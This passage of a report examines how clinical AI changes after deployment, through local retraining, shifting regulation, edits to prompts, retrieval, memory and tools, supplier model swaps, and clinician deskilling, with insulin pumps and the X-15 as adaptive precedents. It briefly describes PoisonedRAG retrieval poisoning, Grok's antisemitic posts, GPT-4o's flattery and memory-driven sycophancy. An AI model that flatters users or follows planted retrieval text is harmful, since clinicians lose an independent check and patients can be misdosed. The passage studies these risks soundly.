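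Even 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Following Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, Michigan's version caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

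The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on the count, although the older alerts may already have raised the rate. The older alerts may also have influenced the records each hospital used to tune its new version.

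### What local versions cost

The most basic problem is that a single hospital has few cases to test on. If Hospital B measures sensitivity on 1,000 patients, it has 20 cases, and a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that margin to about six points would take 10,000 patients. The non-inferiority test that required about 250 cases would take 12,500 patients at Hospital B. When every hospital has a separate version, hospitals can't pool patients to test one model faster.

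Local testing also needs people whom many hospitals don't employ. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Stanford built to run its own models inside Epic's software. Building it required data scientists who could build models and IT staff who knew the record system, a combination the paper calls "valuable but rare to find". The team ran 12 models silently, and performance on live patients differed from the estimates based on stored records. Research databases are several processing steps removed from live records, so a model that performs well on last year's data may receive different inputs on the ward. A hospital that retrains a model therefore needs a silent trial as well as a test on old cases.

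The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend validating models on local patients and monitoring them continuously. Legal scholars writing in the medical journal *JAMA* thought this might be only an aspiration for many hospitals, particularly smaller community ones (OR Manager, 2025). Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, believes that no health system in the United States can validate an AI algorithm once it is in use, according to *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025). That seems too strong, since four health systems did much of this for Epic's model. But they are large organisations with research staff, and some published their results more than a year after their data ended.

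Separate versions also make safety reports harder to pool. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of infection. If 95 organisations use the same locked version and each reports one missed case a year, the vendor has 95 reports about one model. If each has tuned its own version and only one version has the fault, the vendor has a single report, which looks like a chance error. Reports are of little use for comparison unless they include the version, the threshold and the data used for tuning.

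Local adaptation also makes sites harder to compare. Michigan's lower AUROC could mean that its patients are harder to assess or that its version learned less well. Running each hospital's version at the other would help distinguish these explanations, and no patient records would have to leave either hospital.

### Who answers for a changed model

In the United States, responsibility for an adapted model depends on who made the change and whether the vendor planned it. If the vendor adapts an authorised device to a hospital under a predetermined change control plan, the vendor remains responsible for the device. If the hospital picks a threshold from a range the vendor has validated, the vendor is responsible for the range and the hospital for its choice.

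The rules are much less clear if the hospital retrains the model itself, because neither the FDA's authorisation nor the vendor's plan covers the new version. An FDA regulation exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. It lists physicians, dentists and optometrists as examples but does not mention large hospital groups.

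Hospitals that build their own tools mostly assume the FDA's rules do not apply. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, most academic centres read the law as covering only firms that market products across state lines. Researchers there have proposed overseeing these tools the way the government oversees clinical laboratories, where regulators inspect how a laboratory works instead of authorising each test it develops.

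The scope of FDA oversight has changed even for vendors. Healthcare Dive reported that FDA guidance in 2022 brought software that predicts sepsis or stroke under the agency's oversight. According to Goodman and Morgan's *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), the agency relaxed key requirements for tools that support clinical decisions on 6 January 2026. UC San Diego Health complains in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than record-system vendors for models that do the same job.

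European law is more explicit. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the legal duties of a maker, as long as the system remains high-risk. The original provider no longer counts as that particular system's provider, but it must cooperate and give the hospital the information it needs to comply.

A hospital remains an ordinary user if it moves the model's threshold within a range the vendor planned for in its first assessment. It could become the provider if it retrains the weights on its own initiative.

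Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation also exempts health institutions from the usual certification for devices they make and use themselves. A hospital must still meet the general safety requirements, run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review how it performs in use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well. It cannot make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

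A hospital that retrains a bought model might try to use this exemption by arguing that the original performs badly on its patients. To support that argument, it would need local testing, which many hospitals struggle to do. Under the exemption, it could not pass the retrained model to a separately owned hospital. An in-house device probably also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices, since those apply to products that need an outside assessment. A model that triages emergency patients would still be high-risk, because the Act lists that use separately.

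None of this settles who pays when a patient is harmed. The American Medical Association's framework divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The association also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can shift the cost of a claim between parties. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is persuasive for a locked product but weaker for a model that a hospital has retrained on records the maker has never seen.

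### A separate framework for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, another former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. Gottlieb had already criticised the FDA's approach in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025).

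The case for a middle way is fairly strong. A teaching hospital that improves its own sepsis model every few months could not easily seek clearance each time, but its patients face the same risks as patients at a hospital that buys its model. Academic centres are also the most likely to have the staff to test a model properly. In February 2026, University of California Health, which has six academic health centres, proposed a similar approach, using regulatory sandboxes in which hospitals could try out AI under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed (*Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, 2026).

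The objections come mostly from people who were discussing other proposals. UC San Diego Health, itself an academic centre, argues that the same rules should apply whoever builds the tool. Missed sepsis is just as harmful to a patient when a university wrote the software. In *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026), a commenter on a plan for generative AI says that validation has to reach beyond academic medical centres. The results for Epic's model support that concern, since its accuracy differed between specialist centres and systems that included community hospitals.

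A separate framework would also have to define which models and hospitals it covers. If a university hospital retrains a vendor's model, Congress would have to decide whether the hospital has "developed" it, and whether the university's affiliated community hospitals may use the retrained model. A narrow definition would exclude most local adaptation, but a broad one would allow use of the model at hospitals that lack the staff whose expertise justified the lighter rules.

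## When behaviour changes but the weights do not

A hospital or its supplier can change the output doctors get from a generative AI system without retraining it. Editing one sentence of the system's instructions may be enough.

Suppose a regulator has authorised a system that advises doctors on enoxaparin, a drug for blood clots. A doctor types a question, the software looks up the patient's test results and the hospital's prescribing guideline, and a language model writes the answer. What the doctor reads depends on eight things:

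output = F(weights, input, instructions, documents, memory, tools, settings, chance)

Locking the model fixes only the weights. The input differs from patient to patient, and its format can also change, as it did when the Boston hospital's new record system recoded every measurement. The other six factors can all change while the patient's details stay the same.

The usual treatment dose of enoxaparin is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day, or once a day if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml a minute. A patient who weighs 80 kg and has a clearance of 28 should get 80 mg once a day. A system that did not account for the low clearance would recommend 80 mg twice a day, which could cause serious bleeding.

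### Instructions and documents

The maker writes standing instructions that go to the model with every question. Suppose one instruction is to ask for a kidney result if the record lacks one. Doctors complain that the system asks too many questions, so an engineer adds a line telling it to answer briefly and avoid follow-up questions. When the result is missing, the model may now answer as if the kidneys were normal.

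In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which was not a regulated product, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, said that an update to the code that prepared Grok's inputs had caused this by restoring old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours and, according to xAI, was independent of the underlying language model. Changing instructions can also repair behaviour quickly, which is why OpenAI changed them first when GPT-4o became too flattering.

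Changing the documents can have similar effects. Many systems use *retrieval*, which means they cut a document collection into short passages, rank the passages by how closely they match the question, and give the model only the top few. Suppose the enoxaparin system gives the model five passages, and the one about kidney function usually ranks fourth. The pharmacy then adds a new guideline on clots in pregnancy. Three of its passages rank above the one about kidneys, which drops to seventh. The model doesn't receive that passage and gets the dose wrong, even though every document in the collection is correct.

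Adding a few documents can change a model's answer, even when the model retrieves from a very large collection. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the models gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time. The researchers wrote those texts to be retrieved, so an ordinary new guideline would be much less likely to have this effect.

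Freezing the documents would often be worse than letting them change. A bank that checks payments against a sanctions list must use the current list, and a dosing system should follow a new safety warning on the day it appears. The maker therefore needs to be able to change the documents and test the answers afterwards.

### Memory and tools

Some systems save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Suppose a doctor asks about several patients with failing kidneys in March, and the system saves a note that this doctor prefers once-daily doses. In June the doctor asks about a patient with healthy kidneys. Because of the note, the system suggests one dose a day, which is half the treatment the patient needs, while a colleague who asks the same question gets the right dose.

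Memory of this kind is much like continuous learning. Information the system receives in use changes its later answers, nobody reviews each change, and a false note can cause errors just as a false training record can. However, staff can read and delete notes, which they cannot do with a change spread over millions of weights.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured one effect of memory in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how readily models agreed with each user when given that history. A stored profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect differed between models, and the study was not done in a clinic. But a dosing system that agreed with a doctor more as it stored more information about them would be a less useful check on that doctor's mistakes.

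The software also relies on tools, such as a calculator for kidney function. Different formulas can give different results for the same patient. If the hospital switches to a calculator that uses another formula, the patient with a clearance of 28 might have a result of 34 and receive the full dose, even though the language model followed the guideline correctly.

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that connecting an agent to another specialist model, archive or data source often does more to make it ready for use than another round of fine-tuning. This is their judgement from reading the literature, not a measurement. They also treat agents that improve themselves through experience in hospitals as an aspiration, and say that no current system runs whole clinical workflows fully on its own. If they are right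 about new connections, a regulator that reviewed every retraining but no new connections would often miss the larger change.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The settings include how much computation the model may use for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A maker that lowered this limit to save money could therefore weaken its product without changing the weights.

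Another setting, *temperature*, controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. The model gives each possible next word a probability. If "once" has a probability of 90% and "twice" 10%, a system with a temperature of 1 will write "twice" in one answer out of ten. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable word, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model with unchanged weights often gives different answers to the same input. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A supplier's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but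 if two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, or pieces of text, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42.

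Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so a model can change its wording without changing its advice. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers were right. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of questions, with settings that should have removed randomness, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The same rounding differences would almost never matter for a model that produces a single risk score, because they could change an alert only for a patient exactly at the threshold.

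A maker can get repeatable answers if it runs the model itself and accepts slower software. If it rents the model, it usually depends on the supplier to offer them.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppliers usually offer a hosted model under a general name, which points to whichever version is current, and under dated names, which are each meant to keep pointing to the same version. If the enoxaparin system uses the general name, its weights can change overnight without its maker changing anything.

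The best-known measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite numbers identified correctly | 84% | 51% |
| Generated programs that ran without editing | 52% | 10% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
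| US medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The results did not prove that GPT-4 had become less capable, though many people read them that way. The programs failed mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The study originally used only prime numbers in its first test, so a model could score well by always answering "prime", as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out. The figures in the table come from a later version that added composite numbers.

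The distinction matters less for a hospital. If its software expected plain code or a dose in a fixed format, a few extra marks could stop the software working. On the medical questions, the score fell by only about four points, but 12% of the answers changed, more of them for the worse than for the better. A hospital that monitored only the score would have missed most of these changes.

These models are long obsolete, but suppliers still change what customers receive, sometimes unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the service that supplies its Claude models. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different use. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August 2025 and, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault put Thai or Chinese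 characters into some answers to English questions. None of the three was a planned change of model, so a customer who had chosen a dated version could still have received worse answers.

### Users change too

A patient's outcome depends on the doctor as well as the system's output, and using the system can change how the doctor works. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without.

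Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

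The study suggests that doctors who get used to the software search less well without it, but it can't establish this. It didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so the patients may have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those that used AI. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. If lost skill were the only cause, the software should have made up for at least some of it, so the patients or the workload had probably changed too. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

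Users' reliance on a system matters most when the system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment did not measure how reliance grows over time. But if doctors learn to trust one version of a product and the supplier then replaces it with a worse one, they will probably trust the new version too for a while.

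Exposure can also make people rely on a system less. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. However, their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the following months, so the fatigue seems to have come from the number of reminders, especially repeated ones.

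### The FDA's questions about generative devices

The FDA raised many of these problems on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not draft guidance, does not change policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal powers it would need.

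As Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains, the FDA recognises that a device can change through its prompts, retrieval, guardrails, user interface and the logic that connects its parts, as well as through the model. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists three ways a device can change: the maker changes something deliberately, the model evolves by itself, or the supplier updates the model.

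The FDA has not decided how strictly to control such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from the maker recording a change in its own quality system to the FDA authorising it first. For the enoxaparin system, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions might need only a record, while a new language model might need FDA authorisation. An edit like the request for brief answers is harder to judge, because it looks stylistic but changes the dose.

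A maker could use the tests a device passed before release as a baseline and repeat them after each change. These would include repeatability tests. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests asking the same question several times, rewording it, changing the order of the inputs and holding long conversations. The maker would have to test the finished device as hospitals use it, rather than the language model alone.

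A predetermined change control plan might cover some changes, but Hall Render notes that makers may find it hard to specify generative AI changes in advance. A maker can describe how it will test a supplier's next model but can't say what that model will be like. A plan that allowed "any later version that passes these tests" would depend almost entirely on the tests.

The FDA also asks how device makers could detect a supplier's updates and respond to them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Suppliers could also send the FDA a confidential *master file* on a model, including its training data, its known failures and the supplier's commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Filing would be voluntary, and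 the FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The file would help reviewers understand a model, but a supplier that broke its commitments could still replace the model without warning.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived, with widely varying advice. One disagreement is over what to test. The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with broad tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by checks in practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing general "competency" and argues that testing the particular tasks a device is for would avoid implying that it has human-like abilities. Narrow tests would also be easier to repeat after every change, but broad ones are more likely to catch an unexpected side effect.

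Commenters also differ on how much regulation the risks justify. The FDA is considering whether to treat devices used by patients as riskier, because patients may be unable to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber opposes this presumption and wants the agency to consider the steps between an answer and treatment, such as a visit to a doctor. It also fears that sorting devices into a grid of risk levels would lead makers to design around the boundaries.

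Healthcare providers told the FDA that device makers should be responsible for safety and performance. Their case is strong when a supplier replaces a model, because a hospital may have no way of knowing about the change. But the device maker may not know either, and the supplier, which does know, is not the company applying to the FDA.

People in the industry disagree about the proposal to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring. Innolitics told its clients that if they answered only one of the 26 questions, it should be the one about this proposal. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, was much less receptive to new monitoring duties in an earlier consultation on AI devices in general. According to Healthcare Dive, AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules were robust and that duplicating them could undermine safety as well as innovation. The FDA has also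 asked whether independent organisations could run some of the tests. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* describes AdvaMed's earlier objection that outside laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product properly.

### What to lock and what to record

The maker of the enoxaparin system could save a snapshot of the model version, instructions, document collection, stored notes, tool versions and settings. If a patient bled after a double dose, investigators could see what had changed since the last correct answer. Saving the passages and tool results behind each answer would also help. At 50 kilobytes an answer and 100 patients a day, these would take up less than two gigabytes a year.

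A snapshot can't include weights that the supplier keeps on its own servers, so it would record only a version name, and anyone using it would have to trust the supplier about the rest. It also might not reproduce an answer exactly, because the answer can depend on how busy the server was, which the snapshot doesn't record. It helps explain a bad answer afterwards but doesn't prevent one.

The maker could also pin the supplier's version by using a dated name. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate this now, along with notice of changes. Pinning should prevent the kind of overnight replacement that the 2023 study measured. It has no effect on edited instructions, new documents, notes or tools, and it would not have protected customers from Anthropic's faults. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the maker will have to move to a new model on the supplier's timetable.

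Finally, the maker could set limits on behaviour and check them repeatedly, whatever part of the system had changed. Innolitics has proposed running a fixed test every night to detect when a supplier replaces a model without notice. This would detect large changes within a day but could miss rare faults. If a change causes one dangerous answer in 1,000, a nightly test of 500 cases has only a 39% chance of producing at least one. At the early rate of Anthropic's routing fault, about four of the 500 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and ordinary variation could easily have hidden the effect. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

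Some limits can apply to every answer instead of a sample. The enoxaparin system could use ordinary code to calculate the permitted dose from the patient's weight and kidney function and block any other dose the language model wrote. UpDoc, the conversational device that the FDA cleared in 2025, uses a fixed protocol in a similar way. The code would stop a double dose whether it came from a new model, a missing passage or a misleading note. But it would enforce the wrong dose if the kidney calculator was wrong, and it would not detect a missing warning to stop the drug before surgery.

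None of these methods would show that doctors had stopped checking the answers. To detect this, a hospital has to measure the doctors, for example by recording their decisions before it switches the system on, then having them work without it on some days and comparing the two sets of decisions.

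## Medical devices and flight controllers that adapt in use

Regulators have allowed a few safety-critical products to change their own settings during use. Automated insulin pumps are the clearest example in medicine. The FDA has kept diagnostic AI locked, but an adaptive pump learns from one patient and treats only that patient. In aviation, an adaptive controller flew 65 times on an experimental rocket plane in the 1960s, and the pilot died on the last flight.

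### How the iLet sets and revises doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much can cause seizures or unconsciousness within hours. The right amount varies with meals, exercise, illness and growth.

The iLet bionic pancreas, from the American company Beta Bionics, is a pump that receives a reading from a glucose sensor every five minutes. According to the FDA's (2023) clearance summary, it runs three adaptive controllers in parallel. One supplies the steady background insulin the body needs between meals, one adds correction doses, and one covers meals. At the start, the user enters a body weight but no other information about insulin needs. At each breakfast, lunch or dinner, the user tells the pump whether the meal contains more carbohydrate than usual,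 less, or the usual amount.

Much of what the pump does is react to current glucose, which a locked algorithm could also do, for example by giving extra insulin when glucose reached 200 mg/dl. The pump learns when it changes what it will do the next time the same situation occurs. Suppose it estimates that a usual breakfast needs 8 units and delivers about 75% of that, or 6 units, immediately. Glucose then stays high, and the pump has to add 4 units over the morning, for a total of 10. After several such mornings, it might raise its estimate to 9 units and deliver 6.75 units immediately at the next usual breakfast.

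Some limits stay fixed however much the pump learns. The user chooses a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dl. The pump can't give more than 11.5 units of background insulin an hour, 3 units in one automatic sensor-based correction, or 24 units for a meal. These caps are loose; 11.5 units an hour is 276 units a day, several times what most adults with type 1 diabetes need. They prevent a single enormous dose, but the pump relies on frequent readings to catch smaller errors before they add up.

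If the sensor fails, the pump keeps delivering background insulin based on past needs and accepts readings from finger-prick tests. The FDA summary recommends using this mode for as short a time as possible.

### The randomised trial

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with people's usual insulin treatment plus a glucose sensor. The trial lasted 13 weeks and enrolled 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres. Its main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

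| | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl | 65% | 54% |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 10 | 3 |
| Episodes per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, the iLet lowered HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points more than usual care did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The comparison was fairly demanding because 30% of the usual-care group already had pumps that partly automate insulin.

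The safety result is less certain. The difference in severe low blood sugar was not statistically significant, but 13 episodes are too few to show whether the rates differ. A rough calculation from these counts is consistent with an iLet rate anywhere from less than half to about six times the usual-care rate. Sensor data were more reassuring. The median share of time below 54 mg/dl, a dangerously low level, was 0.3% with the iLet and 0.2% with usual care.

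Two children needed an additional long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even when the pump was delivering as much insulin as its algorithms allowed. A hard limit that protects most users can therefore leave a few undertreated.

Russell and colleagues report no cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin. The FDA summary reports two cases with the iLet, but it covers 440 people, including 114 who used the pump with a faster insulin. Both cases followed failures of the infusion set, which carries insulin under the skin. When the set fails, glucose rises because no insulin is arriving, and a poorly designed learning rule could treat that rise as a sign that the patient needs larger doses.

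The trial did not include an iLet with its learning switched off, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting and how much from reacting every five minutes. The difference between the groups appeared within the first four weeks and then stayed stable, so there was no sign of the doses drifting over 13 weeks.

### Clearing a device that learns

The FDA cleared the iLet's dosing software on 19 May 2023 through the 510(k) pathway, by comparison with Control-IQ, an insulin controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. Control-IQ needs someone to enter background rates, correction factors and the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate, while the iLet calculates these settings automatically. The FDA accepted that difference partly on the evidence of the trial.

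Automated insulin controllers are moderate-risk devices subject to *special controls*, which are requirements the FDA sets for a whole class of product. According to Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, these include clinical data showing that the device performs appropriately for its intended use. The controller must also communicate securely with the sensor and pump, and keep a timestamped log of its state, settings and user inputs. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what happened before a bad dose, even though the pump's behaviour has since changed.

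In effect, the FDA cleared a learning rule. Each pump in the trial started with its user's body weight and adapted its doses to that user, so the trial produced 219 results from the same rule. A comparable trial of a model that learned from all of a hospital's patients would need hundreds of hospitals, each running its own copy.

The iLet's dosing rule changes doses during use, but Beta Bionics has less freedom to change the rule itself. The FDA cleared another version of the software in September 2023. Innolitics describes supporting evidence from 46 children and teenagers who used the iLet with a faster insulin. In April 2026, the FDA cleared a version of the pump together with a predetermined change control plan.

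### Results after release

Most of the later evidence on the iLet comes from its maker, Beta Bionics. The first year's results covered 3,300 users, according to the interview *Real-World Impact of iLet Bionic Pancreas, With Steven Russell, MD, PhD*. In the company's *Two Year Real World Data*, the median user spent 0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dl, or about four minutes a day, well within the American Diabetes Association's goal of no more than 1%. But half of users spent more than four minutes a day below 54 mg/dl, and the median does not show how much more.

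Beta Bionics (2026) now publishes results for every user who has a starting HbA1c and at least two weeks of uploaded data. The two-week rule leaves out anyone who stopped sooner, although the company says it applies "no exclusions". The results have no comparison group. The company also compares a starting HbA1c with a later estimate from sensor readings, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the change of measure.

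Medtronic's 780G also learns during use. Its controller responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing, and it accounts for insulin already given. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, describes records from more than 100,000 users, whose glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dl for an average of 72% of the time and below 70 for 2%. These results don't show that the 780G is better than the iLet, because 780G users may have had better control to begin with.

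These records suggest that a common failure that appears quickly is unlikely in either system. They are weaker evidence about rare failures or the effects of many years of adaptation. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, included four randomised trials, each lasting only 13 weeks.

### How the X-15's controller adjusted itself

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. A small movement of the tail turned the plane sharply at low altitude but did almost nothing near the top of its climb.

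A flight controller's *gain* is how far it moves the control surfaces for a given error. Suppose the pilot wants the nose to rise at 5 degrees a second and it rises at 3, an error of 2. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the tail by 1 degree, and with a gain of 0.1, by 0.2 degrees. A high gain makes the plane follow the pilot closely, but if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last and the plane begins to shake.

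The third X-15 had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which continually searched for the highest safe gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal behind each adjustment as

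y = |filtered controller output| − k

The filter keeps only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The MH-96 had one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw, and did not need to measure the air outside.

The adaptive system worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA found that it steadied the plane much earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s. It also compensated for a distorted tail panel and a slightly misaligned engine. Pilots were less comfortable with losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that tells them the landing gear has moved. Eight electronic components failed during the programme without affecting performance in flight, and only maintenance technicians noticed. Adaptation kept the plane flying normally but could also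 hide a fault from the pilot.

More seriously, a large command from the pilot could push the MH-96's electronics to their limit, which masked the small oscillation that the filter was meant to detect. The rule then raised a gain that was already too high. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

### The accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on 15 November 1967. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to spark and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. The plane drifted slowly to the right while ground control told Adams he was looking "real good".

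Just after the plane reached its peak height of about 266,000 feet, Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the plane in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at the same time, but apparently forgot. About a minute later he reported a spin.

The plane came out of the spin after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so the oscillation left neither under effective control. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started. The X-15 programme ended within a year. One of its pilots recalled the loss as the programme's "death knell" (NASA, 2015).

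The original investigators suggested that Adams had been prone to disorientation. NASA reopened the case decades later because it was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). Barshi and colleagues, who worked on that review, found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned manoeuvres.

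They blame management for not requiring tests of the experimental equipment, and they blame the plane's design and ground control for not warning Adams that his instruments might be wrong. One instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. He also had no reliable backup for it at that altitude.

The adaptive controller did not start this chain of events, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that its oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the plane after Adams had come out of the spin. They think disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that ground control could probably have saved the flight by ending the mission when the faults became clear.

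### What control engineers found later

In 2008 Dydek and colleagues simulated the plane and the MH-96 and made one tail surface 80% less effective. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and entered a spin, and the controller's gains began to oscillate. Unlike the real plane, it did not recover from the spin.

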